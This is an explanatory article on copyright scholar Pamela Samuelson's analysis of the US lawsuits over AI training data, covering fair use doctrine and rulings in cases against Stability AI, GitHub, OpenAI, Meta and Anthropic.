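# Pamela Samuelson on the AI copyright lawsuits: what she said and how the courts ruled

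## The law at issue and how Samuelson approaches it

The AI copyright lawsuits are cases in United States federal courts in which writers, artists, programmers and publishers accuse AI developers of breaking copyright law, mostly by copying works to train models. By November 2025 there were 59. Most are class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone harmed in the same way by the same conduct. The developers' main defence is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying under American law.

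Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, has written and spoken about these cases since 2023. She is the Richard M. Sherman Distinguished Professor of Law and Information there and co-directs the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology, according to the biographical note in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Generative AI Is Terrific, But Is It Really Legal?* (2026). She has worked on conflicts between copyright and new technologies for decades, and the Berkeley Technology Law Journal devoted several articles in a 2024 issue to her work.

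Much of Samuelson's commentary is in the column she writes for *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. *Legal Challenges to Generative AI, Part I* (July 2023) covered the programmers' suit against the code-hosting company GitHub, and *Legal Challenges to Generative AI, Part II* followed in November 2023. *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases* (July 2024), which she had first published on the website Lawfare that February, discussed what courts could order if the plaintiffs won. *Does Using In-Copyright Works as Training Data Infringe?* (November 2025) covered the first two fair use rulings about generative AI.

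Samuelson's longest treatment of the subject is a UCLA Law Review article, *Fair Use Defenses in Disruptive Technology Cases*, which she prepared for the Nimmer Lecture, hosted by UCLA School of Law (2023) on 16 November 2023. In *Generative AI meets copyright* (2023), written for scientists, she warned that if the plaintiffs prevail, the only lawful generative systems in the United States may be those trained on licensed or public domain works. Her fullest recent survey is a keynote at the University of Colorado on 7 November 2025, available as slides, *Generative AI* (2025), and as a transcript in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026).

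Samuelson also takes part in copyright politics. RightsTech's *Copyright and AI* (2024), a trade report on a talk she gave that February, called her a vocal sceptic of expansive copyright. It identified her as co-founder and chair of Authors Alliance, and as a board member of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge, two groups that campaign on digital rights. Authors Alliance speaks for authors who want their work to circulate widely. According to the encyclopedia entry *Pamela Samuelson*, it files amicus briefs, which are written arguments to a court from someone who is not a party to the case. Authors Alliance argued in *Markets Markets Markets (Value!)* (2026) that harm to a market must not by itself defeat fair use, but this is the organisation's position and not evidence of Samuelson's own view. Her own name is on briefs in two of the lawsuits, Thomson Reuters v. Ross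 and Doe v. GitHub.

### Three claims

In *Generative AI Meets Copyright Law* (2023), a guest lecture to Berkeley computing students that October, Samuelson sorted the complaints into three legal questions. They concern copying works to train a model, the model's output, and the loss of copyright information attached to the works.

Training copies are the copies a developer makes to train a model. A company that crawls the web copies each page it collects, copies the material again when it cleans the dataset, and makes further copies during training. Copyright owners have the exclusive right to reproduce their works. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2025), Samuelson told the law professor Alan Rozenshtein that such copying therefore infringes on its face, and that the developer escapes liability only if a defence applies. The dispute over training is thus almost entirely about whether the copying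 is fair use.

The output claim is about what the model produces. An owner also controls derivative works, which are works based on an earlier one, such as a translation or a film of a novel. Several early complaints alleged that everything a model generates is a derivative work of everything it was trained on. Samuelson told the students that being "based upon" another work is not enough. The output must be substantially similar to the original's protected expression, such as the sequence of words in a poem or a well-developed character. Facts, ideas, genre and style are free for anyone to use. Most outputs fall well short of that standard, though she allowed for exceptions. A model may memorise a cartoon character, for example, if its training data holds thousands of pictures of it, and her slides included generated images of Snoopy that looked a good deal like infringement.

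The last claim rests on section 1202 of the Copyright Act, which restricts the removal of copyright management information (CMI), meaning author names, titles, licence terms and similar data attached to a work. Congress passed it in 1998 because it worried that pirates would strip this data from digital files and pass the files on. The test is demanding, because a plaintiff has to prove that the defendant removed the information intentionally and knew or had reason to know that the removal would help someone infringe. The claim appeals to plaintiffs because a court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation without proof of actual loss, and the owner need not have registered the work first.

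Claims about a model's training and its outputs can affect one another. In Sega v. Accolade, a court excused a games company that had copied a rival's program to learn how to make its own games compatible. Samuelson reads the decision as implying that the same copying might have been unfair if the company had aimed to take the program's expression. So a finding that a model's outputs infringe could weaken the developer's defence of its training copies. Conversely, plaintiffs would like courts to find that unlawful training taints the finished model, but as she noted in *How to Think About Remedies*, courts had so far declined to reason that way.

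Samuelson closed the 2023 lecture by saying that the output and copyright management information (CMI) claims did not persuade her and that the serious issue was the copies made for training.

### The four factors, applied to a novel

If a company copies a novel, trains a language model on it and sells access to the model, a court hearing its fair use defence considers four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market or value. The keynote slides give each side's arguments on all four.

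When arguing about the purpose of the use, the novelist points to an exact copy, made for profit, with no comment or criticism added. If the company took the book from a pirate site, the novelist will call that bad faith. The company replies that its purpose is entirely different. Samuelson explained in the keynote that a novelist writes to express ideas and build a world, whereas the developer analyses how words relate to one another. Lawyers call a use with a different purpose or character transformative. Courts have given this great weight since Campbell v. Acuff-Rose (1994), in which the Supreme Court treated a rap parody of a pop song as transformative. People who wanted the original song would not have bought the parody instead.

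Lawyers disagree about how much protection a use still gets from being called "transformative". In Warhol v. Goldsmith (2023), the Supreme Court considered a magazine licence for Andy Warhol's portrait of the singer Prince, which he had based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Court found that the licence served the same purpose as Goldsmith's photograph, because she too licensed her pictures to magazines. Some lawyers conclude that far fewer uses will now count as fair. In her conversation with Rozenshtein, Samuelson called that conclusion "baloney". She pointed out that the Court had named uses that needed no permission from Goldsmith, such as reproducing the portrait in a book about Warhol's art, a market Goldsmith was not in.

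Plaintiffs have another reply, which is central to the training cases. They ask courts to consider the whole chain, from novel to model to output, and whether the output satisfies demand that the novel would otherwise have met. Samuelson objects that an output can convey the same information in different words without infringing copyright.

The nature of the work is a simpler factor. A novel is highly creative, and courts protect creative works more strongly than factual or functional ones. The company will argue that it wanted the text only as data and that most training material was on the open internet, though the second argument is weak if this novel came from a pirate site. Samuelson considers this factor minor in most cases.

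The company copied the whole work, probably several times. Copying that much normally counts against a defendant, but when the purpose is transformative, judges ask whether that purpose made copying the whole work reasonable. The company will argue that training a model on a novel requires copying all of it.

The last fair use factor is the effect on the market for the book. The novelist claims to have lost sales to readers who settle for the model's output, as well as the licence fee that the company never paid. The company answers that the output does not reproduce the book or replace demand for it, and that no licensing market could work because training would require deals with millions of authors.

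Judges weigh the fair use factors together rather than counting them up, and a finding on one tends to influence the rest. Samuelson told the RightsTech audience that once courts call a use transformative, that finding usually affects how they assess the other factors, and that market effect has most often decided the outcome.

### How much a ruling settles

How much a ruling settles depends on the stage of the case. Early on, a defendant can file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to throw out a claim because it would fail even if every alleged fact were true. A judge who denies the motion has decided only that the alleged facts, if proved, could amount to a violation, and usually has not ruled on fair use. A dismissal may not be final either, since judges often let plaintiffs amend the complaint.

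In summary judgment, a judge rules without a trial, after both sides have gathered evidence, because the facts that matter are not in real dispute. The ruling can decide a claim, but only between those parties and on the evidence they put forward. Other trial judges are free to disagree. In June 2025, two judges in the same federal district, ruling two days apart, took different views of training on pirated books. If the facts are in dispute, the judge denies summary judgment and sends the case to trial, which leaves the claim undecided for now. The judge in the Ross case first denied summary judgment and later changed his mind.

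An appeals court's decision binds the trial courts in its region, and a Supreme Court decision binds all trial courts. A settlement, however large, creates no precedent. When Samuelson described one trial judge's holding that authors have no right to control licensing for training, she immediately added that nobody knew whether it would survive an appeal. At the American Academy of Arts and Sciences panel, she guessed that the fair use cases would take five years, perhaps ten, to resolve.

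### Reading new cases through old machines

Because there is so little appellate law on AI, Samuelson looks to cases about earlier technologies. She took this approach before the AI lawsuits, surveying some thirty years of fair use decisions in *Unbundling Fair Uses* (2009). In *Fair Use Defenses in Disruptive Technology Cases*, she traces the idea of market harm through disputes since the 1970s and concludes that the AI suits will probably depend on it too.

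In the Supreme Court's best-known case of this kind, the film studio Universal sued Sony over the Betamax video recorder, arguing that every viewer who taped a broadcast infringed copyright and that Sony had helped. The Court ruled for Sony in 1984, five to four. It held that recording a programme to watch later was fair use, even though viewers copied the whole programme and transformed nothing. Samuelson cites the case for the point that speculation about harm is not enough.

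Courts reached opposite results in two photocopying cases. In Williams & Wilkins v. United States, a publisher sued over copies of journal articles that government medical librarians had made for researchers. The librarians won by one vote, and the Supreme Court split four to four, which left the result standing. In the later case, American Geophysical Union v. Texaco, scientists at a commercial firm had copied articles, and the firm lost. According to Samuelson, the difference was that the Copyright Clearance Center had since begun to offer licences for this kind of copying, so Texaco had bypassed a market that had previously failed to form.

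The closest comparison to AI training is book scanning. Google scanned millions of books from research libraries, without permission, to build a search index that showed users short snippets. An appeals court held that this was fair use because the purpose was highly transformative, indexing a book requires copying all of it, and the snippets were too scattered to replace the book. In Hachette v. Internet Archive, by contrast, an online library lent out scanned books one reader at a time and lost. Samuelson explains that the library's borrowers read the books as books, while Google mostly used them for purposes unrelated to enjoying their expression. She puts AI training in the same category as Google's use.

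Samuelson concludes from these cases that a large number of copies does not by itself show harm, because courts look for actual damage or a meaningful likelihood of it. A plaintiff's willingness to sell a licence does not establish a loss either, since any plaintiff could claim to be willing, which would make the argument circular. Good evidence of harm has been scarce, and in the keynote discussion she named the suit against the file-sharing service Napster as a rare case in which the court saw real data. By early 2024 she was predicting that proving harm would be the AI plaintiffs' biggest challenge.

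A member of the keynote audience pointed out a weakness in the comparison with Google Books. Google's index directed readers to books they might then buy, whereas a chatbot doesn't have to direct them anywhere and may produce something that competes with the book. Samuelson answered that visual artists face more risk of market harm than programmers who posted their code for free, and she did not claim that the precedent covers everyone equally. Texaco also becomes more useful to plaintiffs as licensing spreads, and she has long thought that Getty Images, which already sold licences for training on its photographs, had a stronger case than individual artists. She conceded that there is something unappealing about a rule under which a company that copies billions of works pays nothing because licensing them all is impractical, while one that copies a few has to pay.

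Some people object to requiring copyright owners to prove harm. Samuelson opened the keynote with a 1982 complaint by David Ladd, then head of the US Copyright Office, that the demand for proof of harm had become an "assault weapon" against copyright. A newer theory, market dilution, would count the harm from large numbers of competing AI-written works, even if none of them copied anything.

Samuelson often puts forecasts, arguments about what the law should be and descriptions of rulings within a few lines of each other, so a reader has to keep them apart. In *Does Using In-Copyright Works as Training Data Infringe?* she describes a judge's view that evidence of market dilution would often defeat fair use. She predicts that this view will be challenged on appeal and argues that the judge's analysis piles one speculation on another. An appeal would confirm her prediction whichever side won,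 but it would not show that her argument was right. Similarly, when she called the output and copyright management information (CMI) claims unpersuasive in October 2023, she was judging their merits, not predicting how courts would rule. A court could let those claims proceed without proving any forecast of hers wrong.

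## The first complaints: Andersen v. Stability AI, Doe v. GitHub, and Tremblay and Silverman v. OpenAI

Most of the programmers, artists and authors who brought the first class actions over generative AI alleged not only that developers had copied works for training, but also that the systems' output infringed or that developers had removed copyright management information (CMI). Samuelson found both of these additional claims unpersuasive. The complaints resemble one another partly because the same lawyers wrote them. The law firm Perkins Coie noted that the team that sued over GitHub's coding assistant went on to sue the makers of three image generators, and the same lawyers later represented the authors who sued OpenAI and Meta. All of these class actions began in the federal trial court for Northern California.

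### Images: Andersen v. Stability AI

The artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt on 13 January 2023, according to Center for Art Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Artists' Intellectual Property* (2024). Stability AI makes Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, and the other two companies offer their own image generators. The artists alleged that Stability had downloaded perhaps millions of copyrighted pictures and stored them in the software as compressed copies, according to The Art Newspaper's *Artists and visual media company sue AI image generator for copyright breach* (2023).

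The artists argued that if Stable Diffusion stores their pictures, the model is itself an infringing copy or derivative work, and any company that distributes it is distributing their art. They also called it a "collage tool" and argued that if it can only recombine what it stores, every image it makes is a derivative work, no matter what the image looks like.

Samuelson rejected both conclusions in her July 2023 *Science* article, *Generative AI meets copyright*. She called the claim that the model contains copies factually and technically inaccurate. By her account, training extracts statistical relations among small elements of the pictures and produces a very large set of numbers representing concepts, such as a cat playing with a ball on a linoleum floor. Copyright does not cover such concepts, nor does it give a photographer exclusive rights to features such as a cat's nose.

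The artists conceded in their complaint that no output was likely to closely match any particular training image. Samuelson therefore expected their claim about the outputs to fail for lack of substantial similarity, unless a court overturned decades of precedent. She made an exception for images repeated heavily in the training data, such as Mickey Mouse, although the infringer might then be the user who requested the image, not the developer. Developers can reduce the risk by deleting duplicates and filtering outputs. That same week, in a review also titled *Generative AI meets copyright*, she advised them to adopt such measures to strengthen their fair use defence.

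That left the training copies, which Stability would have to defend as fair use. Samuelson noted that the artists had put their work on the open internet, and that LAION, a German non-profit, had compiled the dataset rather than Stability. It contained 5.85 billion links to images with descriptions, and Stability trained on a subset of 600 million. She thought LAION had very likely acted lawfully, because European law lets research organisations copy works for data mining, but that exemption does not cover Stability's own copying in the United States. She expected Stability to rely on Google v. Oracle (2021), in which the Supreme Court weighed the public benefit of Google's copying against Oracle's lost licence revenue. She gave the company "a reasonable chance of prevailing" on the copyright claims, and warned that rulings might take years.

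#### The comparison with Getty Images

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability separately in February 2023 over the use of 12 million of its images. Samuelson thought Getty had a stronger case on market harm than the artists did, because Stability could have bought a licence from Getty, but nobody could have sold it a licence covering every artist whose work it used.

Samuelson did not think the existence of a licensing market could decide the case by itself, though. The discussion site Reddit had just announced that anyone training on its posts would need a licence, and in her October 2023 lecture she asked whether copying the posts before the announcement was fair because no market had existed at the time. A rule like that would excuse early developers and make later ones pay. The same problem remains for any plaintiff who starts selling licences only after the copying.

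Getty made a more modest claim about outputs than the artists did, pointing to particular images. Samuelson still doubted that Getty could prove those images were substantially similar to its photographs.

Getty also sued in Britain, where it lost most of its case in November 2025. Press Gazette reported that Getty had dropped a key part of its case during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. On the remaining claim about the model, the judge heard expert evidence and found that Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of Getty's images. That finding supports Samuelson's description of the technology, but it rests on British law and the evidence in that trial, so it does not bind American courts. Getty had moved its American suit from Delaware to Northern California in August 2025.

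#### Two rulings on the artists' complaint

Judge William Orrick signalled his view of the artists' case before ruling, and on 18 October 2023 Samuelson told her students that he planned to dismiss the derivative work claim and let the artists try again. She also devoted a column to the Stability suits, which was published online two days later.

On 30 October, Orrick dismissed the copyright claims of McKernan and Ortiz, who had not registered their works, and all the claims against Midjourney and DeviantArt. He kept only Andersen's claim that Stability had copied her registered works for training. The artists had argued that because Stability copied their pictures whole, every output was necessarily derivative. According to Techdirt's *The AI Copyright Hype* (2024), the court rejected that argument, in part because the artists were unlikely to be able to show substantial similarity. Orrick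 also told them to explain whether "compressed copies" meant that the model held the pictures themselves or only instructions from which it could construct something like them.

The artists amended their complaint that November, adding seven plaintiffs and another defendant, Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion. They also offered stronger evidence. They cited experiments in which researchers got image models to reproduce some of their training images, and a statement by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them.

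This time, in a ruling on 12 August 2024, Orrick let the copyright claims against all four companies proceed. He found it plausible that the model contained protected works, and said that storing them in mathematical form did not defeat the claim at that stage. He also allowed a claim that Stability had induced its users to infringe, but dismissed the CMI claims for good.

Between the first ruling and the second, the artists' allegations changed more than Orrick's view of the law. He held that if a model can reproduce some of the pictures used to train it, the artists may try to prove that it contains them. He did not hold that every output is a derivative work. Samuelson's statement that the images are not in the model is thus a disputed question of fact in this case. The extraction research suggests that she stated this too categorically, at least for images that recur often in the data,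 though she had already allowed for that with her Mickey Mouse example. She does not appear to have published a comment on the second ruling, issued in August 2024.

The court has not yet ruled on fair use. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 Orrick gave the artists about three more months, over Stability's opposition. He will hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action and whether to decide it without a trial. He has set no trial date and wrote that he did not expect to grant further delays. The copyright claims continue against all four companies, as do trademark-related claims against Midjourney.

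### Code: Doe v. GitHub

Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI in November 2022. Signature Resolution (2025) describes the suit as possibly the first class action over generative AI. It concerned Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on billions of lines of public code, and Copilot, a subscription service built on Codex that suggests code as a programmer types. The plaintiffs had published code on GitHub under open-source licences, which let anyone reuse the code on certain conditions, usually including credit to the author.

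Samuelson devoted her July 2023 column to Doe v. GitHub. She was most puzzled that the programmers accused the companies of software piracy on an unprecedented scale but did not sue for copyright infringement. She suggested that they might still be registering their copyrights, which an American owner must do before suing for infringement. Or they might want to avoid a fight over fair use, which may be no defence to a claim about CMI or a broken licence. She thought the companies would have a plausible fair use defence, and compared Copilot's suggestions with the snippets in Google's book search. The comparison has a weakness, because Copilot's users want the code itself and don't need to find the program it came from.

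The programmers relied instead on breach of the open-source licences and on section 1202. GitHub responded to the licence claim by arguing that users had accepted its terms of service, which permit it to store, analyse and share their code. Users who make their code public also permit other users to reproduce it, but only on GitHub, whereas Copilot suggests code in any editor where a subscriber has installed it.

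#### How the section 1202 claim works

Suppose a programmer called Rosa publishes a forty-line function that converts dates between calendars. At the top she puts her name, a copyright notice and a licence that lets anyone use the code if they keep those lines. OpenAI trains Codex on it. Later a stranger types the first line of a similar function, and Copilot supplies the other thirty-nine. They match Rosa's except for one renamed variable, and her notice is missing.

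Rosa can easily show that her name, notice and licence terms count as CMI. She must also show that the companies intentionally removed or altered it, with reason to know that this would help someone infringe or hide an infringement. Another part of section 1202 covers anyone who distributes copies of a work knowing that someone has removed its CMI without permission, and it requires the same knowledge about infringement.

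Samuelson thought the knowledge requirements could defeat the claim. She cited Stevens v. CoreLogic, in which a photographer of houses for sale sued because CoreLogic's software lost the data embedded in his pictures when it resized them for property listings. He lost in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because he could not show that CoreLogic had removed the data intentionally or that the loss would help anyone infringe.

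The programmers pursued such a difficult claim because of the money at stake. They estimated that Copilot had committed 3.6 million violations, which comes to $9 billion at the minimum damages of $2,500 each. They also cited a study that found that Copilot's suggestions matched its training data about one per cent of the time. Samuelson asked her students whether that was enough to make Copilot an infringer.

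#### Must the copy be identical?

Judge Jon Tigar first ruled on 11 May 2023, according to *How Can AI Models Legally Obtain Training Data?* (McCarthy, 2023). A later order from the Northern District of California (2024) lists the results. The licence claims survived, as did the section 1202 claims about removing CMI and distributing copies without it. Tigar dismissed the claims of fraud, negligence and unfair competition, among others, but let the programmers amend most of them. Samuelson reported in her column that the two main claims would go ahead, and added that it was far from clear that courts would find Copilot or Codex unlawful.

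In January 2024 Tigar reinterpreted section 1202 as requiring an identical copy, which the programmers had not adequately alleged. They amended their complaint, but he dismissed the claim for good in June. He allowed an immediate appeal on 27 September 2024, according to Sinatra's *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (2024).

Under Tigar's test, Rosa's claim could fail because of the renamed variable. Publishers objected that this made the law too easy to evade. STM, an association of scientific publishers, argued in a joint brief with the Authors Guild and others that section 1202 does not contain the word "identical", and that the test leaves text especially exposed because text is easy to alter. But programmers and writers often produce similar passages. Without some limit, a person who wrote something close to an existing work and left out its author's name could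 face a claim for thousands of dollars, perhaps with no fair use defence.

Several organisations connected with Samuelson took part in the appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge filed a joint brief supporting the developers (EFF, 2025), and Authors Alliance filed its own (Authors Alliance, 2025). The Berkeley law clinic named after her filed one for a group of intellectual property professors.

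The Ninth Circuit was asked whether section 1202 requires an identical copy, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*. The three judges affirmed the dismissal on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Eric Miller (2026) framed their conclusion around the words "remove or alter". He wrote that, on the programmers' own account, Copilot and Codex create new works that never contained the CMI, so nobody removes it from an existing copy. This seems to defeat Rosa's claim even if Copilot reproduces her function perfectly. The programmers had alleged that Copilot sometimes produced identical code, and had given "essentially verbatim" examples.

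Rosa might argue instead that OpenAI deleted her notice while preparing the training data. The programmers tried a version of this argument, but the judges refused to consider it because the programmers had not given the court enough notice that they wanted to pursue a theory about inputs, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. The decision therefore does not settle whether stripping CMI from training data breaks the law, which limits how far developers can rely on it. The technology trade association CCIA nevertheless announced in the headline of *Doe v. Github* (2026) that the court had saved AI training. Writing for EFF, Mullin (2026) described the ruling more narrowly in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, as the defeat of an attempt to stretch a limited provision into a new source of liability.

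Samuelson had identified the weak claim in 2023, but she stressed the problem of knowledge in her column, and the judges decided the case on removal. She came closer in her October lecture, when she asked whether anyone removes CMI at all, either in training a model or in generating output. The Ninth Circuit has now answered that question for output. She does not appear to have commented publicly on the decision. The programmers still have two claims for breach of contract, which were not part of the appeal.

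### Books: Tremblay and Silverman v. OpenAI

The novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on 28 June 2023. The comedian Sarah Silverman and the writers Christopher Golden and Richard Kadrey sued OpenAI on 7 July, and they also sued Meta over its LLaMA models. The plaintiffs alleged that the companies had trained on their books, which OpenAI had probably obtained from pirate sites. As evidence, they showed that ChatGPT could summarise the books in detail. They also repeated the artists' broadest argument, that every output is an infringing derivative work because the model depends on expression taken from the books.

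Samuelson covered these suits in her October 2023 lecture and noted that the claims were the same as in Andersen. She thought courts might treat language models more leniently than image generators, because a language model may hold its training material in a more abstract form and because books contain much that copyright does not protect. She thought courts might be more lenient still about code, since it is functional and much of it is open source. She was interested in the detailed summaries as possible infringements. The Copyright Act lists a condensation as an example of a derivative work, so a close enough summary is more likely to infringe than most chatbot output. She also asked her students whether Meta's fair use defence would be tainted if it had trained on a collection of 190,000 pirated books.

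Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in the Meta case before the judge in the OpenAI cases did. On 20 November 2023 he called it "nonsensical" to treat the LLaMA models as derivative works, since nobody could understand them as a recasting or adaptation of the authors' books. He also rejected the claim about outputs, because the authors had not described any output, let alone one that reproduced part of a book. He disagreed with their argument that they did not have to show similarity between the outputs and their books because Meta had copied the books whole for training. Meta had not asked him to dismiss the claim about the training copies, and he decided that claim in 2025.

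Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reached the same result on OpenAI's outputs on 12 February 2024. The authors had accused OpenAI of vicarious infringement, meaning that it profited from infringement it had the power to stop. That claim requires somebody to have infringed, but the authors had not alleged that any particular output was substantially similar, "or similar at all", to their books. They offered the ChatGPT summaries as evidence of what OpenAI had trained on, not as infringing copies.

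She also dismissed their CMI claims. The authors had alleged that OpenAI removed their names during training, but the ChatGPT answers attached to their complaints included those names repeatedly. She dismissed the negligence and unjust enrichment claims too. OpenAI, like Meta, had not challenged the claim about training copies at this stage, so that claim survived without a ruling on its merits. Part of a claim under California's unfair competition law also survived.

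Chhabria threw out a claim that LLaMA itself infringes, and Orrick later let a claim that Stable Diffusion infringes proceed, but the two claims rested on different allegations. The authors had argued that LLaMA was derivative because it could not work without information extracted from their books. By 2024 the artists were alleging that Stable Diffusion could reproduce their pictures. Samuelson had objected in 2023 to treating a work as derivative merely because it is "based upon" another, and that objection is a much stronger answer to the authors' argument than to the artists' amended one.

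Samuelson does not appear to have written at length about either of the rulings on books. Both fit what she told her students, that the training copies were the serious issue. The plaintiffs dropped the output and CMI claims from their next complaint against OpenAI, and in July 2024 Martínez-Olguín dismissed what remained of the unfair competition claim. Only the claim about training copies remained when a judicial panel sent the cases to New York in April 2025 to join the other suits there against OpenAI and Microsoft.

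## Kadrey v. Meta and Bartz v. Anthropic

In February 2024, when authors and artists had filed 16 lawsuits against AI developers, Samuelson told the RightsTech audience that the plaintiffs would find actual harm hardest to prove. She thought plaintiffs that already ran licensing programmes, such as the New York Times, Universal Music and Getty Images, had better chances.

Developers had reason to worry too. According to the abstract for her Stanford talk on 13 November 2024, Stanford HAI's *Will Copyright Derail Generative AI Technologies?* (2024), Samuelson planned to explain why judges might find the developers' favourite precedents less helpful than they hoped. By then there were thirty lawsuits. The first two fair use rulings on generative AI came in June 2025, and they bear on both forecasts.

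### Kadrey, factor by factor

Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, were by then suing Meta over its Llama models. Meta had first tried to license books and discussed spending up to $100 million. It found that individual authors, not publishers, generally held the rights, and only one publisher quoted a price. In spring 2023, after the question had reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a "shadow library" that offers free downloads of copyrighted works. It downloaded at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books from LibGen and similar collections.

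On 25 June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* On the purpose of the use, he saw no serious question that training was highly transformative, since people read the plaintiffs' books for entertainment or education but use Llama to edit emails, translate text or write code. Meta expected its generative AI to earn between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. He counted this commercial motive against the company, but not heavily enough to change the result on the purpose factor.

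The nature of the works favoured the authors, and here the precedents did not help Meta. Meta argued that it wanted only statistical information from the books, and compared itself to Google in the book-scanning case and to Accolade, the games company that copied Sega's code. Chhabria replied that word order, word choice and syntax are how writers express themselves. He pointed out that Google's index would have worked just as well on books full of gibberish, but a language model needs good writing. His reasoning supports Samuelson's Stanford warning. It also counts against her view that AI training, like Google Books, is a non-expressive use. Losing on this factor did Meta little harm, because courts rarely give it much weight.

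Meta had copied every book in full. Chhabria found that reasonable because whole books train a model better than partial ones, and he doubted that the amount copied mattered much, since Llama would not reproduce the books.

The remaining factor was the effect on the market, which Chhabria called the most important. The authors' first theory was that readers could get the books' text from Llama instead of buying the books. But neither side's expert could make the model produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books, even with prompts designed to extract them. In her November 2025 slides, Samuelson attributes this to Meta's "output filters". Chhabria instead said that Meta had trained its models further so that they would not reproduce such text. The difference matters somewhat in practice because anyone can download Llama, and a filter on Meta's own service would not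 affect a downloaded copy.

The authors mainly argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected this argument as circular, a flaw Samuelson had also criticised, and considered it irrelevant whether a market for training licences existed. If other courts agree, Getty, the Times and Universal will gain much less from their licensing programmes than Samuelson had expected.

The remaining theory was market dilution, the harm from a flood of competing AI-written works. The plaintiffs had not mentioned it in their complaint or their own motion for summary judgment. Their evidence was a short passage in an expert's report about AI-written books appearing on Amazon. Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on the plaintiffs' sales. Although a defendant has the burden of proving fair use, Chhabria held that the plaintiffs could not rebut Meta's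 evidence with speculation.

Samuelson's forecast about harm was right in this case, since the authors lost for lack of proof. But Chhabria wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal "in many circumstances", and that plaintiffs with better evidence of market effects would often win. Samuelson summarised the judge's forecast on one slide as "Prediction: most training data uses of works will infringe if evidence of market dilution". He did not need that prediction to decide the case, and his ruling covers only the thirteen authors because he had not certified a class.

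### Bartz and its three uses

Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup of the same court had ruled on a similar suit that the novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers had brought against Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. According to *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 it switched to buying printed books and spent many millions of dollars on them. Contractors cut the books from their bindings, scanned them and threw them away. Anthropic kept all the files in a central library and chose books from it for training.

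Anthropic argued that all this copying had one purpose, training. Alsup instead divided it into three uses and judged each separately.

He held that the training itself was fair use, and compared the models to a reader who hopes to become a writer. He assumed that the models had memorised some books almost word for word. But Anthropic's filters kept that text from users, and the authors did not allege that any infringing output had reached the public. He also held that authors have no right to a market in training licences, even if one could develop.

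Scanning the purchased books was fair use for a narrower reason. Each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned, which saved shelf space and made the text searchable. The scanning did not increase the number of copies, and Anthropic did not share the scans outside the company.

Alsup ruled that keeping the pirated books was not fair use. Anthropic had kept even those it had decided never to train on, and he found that the pirated copies had displaced sales "copy for copy".

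The two judges' findings on the four factors compare as follows:

| Factor | Meta's training | Anthropic's training | Scanning bought books | Keeping pirated books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favours Meta | Favours Anthropic | Favours Anthropic | Favours authors |
| Nature of the work | Favours authors | Favours authors | Favours authors | Favours authors |
| Amount copied | Favours Meta | Favours Anthropic | Favours Anthropic | Favours authors |
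| Market effect | Favours Meta | Favours Anthropic | Neutral | Favours authors |
| Result | Fair | Fair | Fair | Not fair |

Samuelson told Rozenshtein, when describing Alsup's decision, that Anthropic had used the books for non-expressive purposes. The wording is hers. Alsup accepted that Anthropic had chosen the books for the quality of their expression, so the second factor went against the company, as her slides acknowledge.

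### The $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup planned a trial over the pirated books for December 2025. In his *Order on Class Certification*, he let the plaintiffs represent other copyright owners whose books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. The class covered about half a million books that had both a copyright registration and an ISBN or Amazon number. Samuelson said that neither side had asked for this class. But the plaintiffs had proposed a class for pirated works, though perhaps not one with those limits.

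The size of the class made a trial dangerous for Anthropic. Statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of actual loss, start at $750 for each work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 500,000 works, damages could have ranged from $375 million to $75 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book.

Samuelson called the settlement the safe choice for Anthropic. She thought it might give the company an advantage over OpenAI, which she said had also used pirated books. She doubted that authors would receive $3,000 each. Authors had brought the suit, but she expected publishers to take much of the money because they own the copyright in many of the books.

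Alsup criticised the first version of the settlement but later gave it preliminary approval, the last approval confirmed so far. He explained his reasons in a memorandum dated 17 October in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). The law firm BakerHostetler's page *Bartz v. Anthropic* lists a fairness hearing on the settlement for 23 April 2026. The settlement compensates owners for the pirated copies and leaves Alsup's ruling on training unreviewed by the Ninth Circuit.

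### Where the judges agree and disagree

In her slides, Samuelson says the judges agreed that training has a highly transformative purpose, that the developers chose books for their expressiveness, and that authors have no right to control licensing for training. She says they disagreed about piracy and market dilution.

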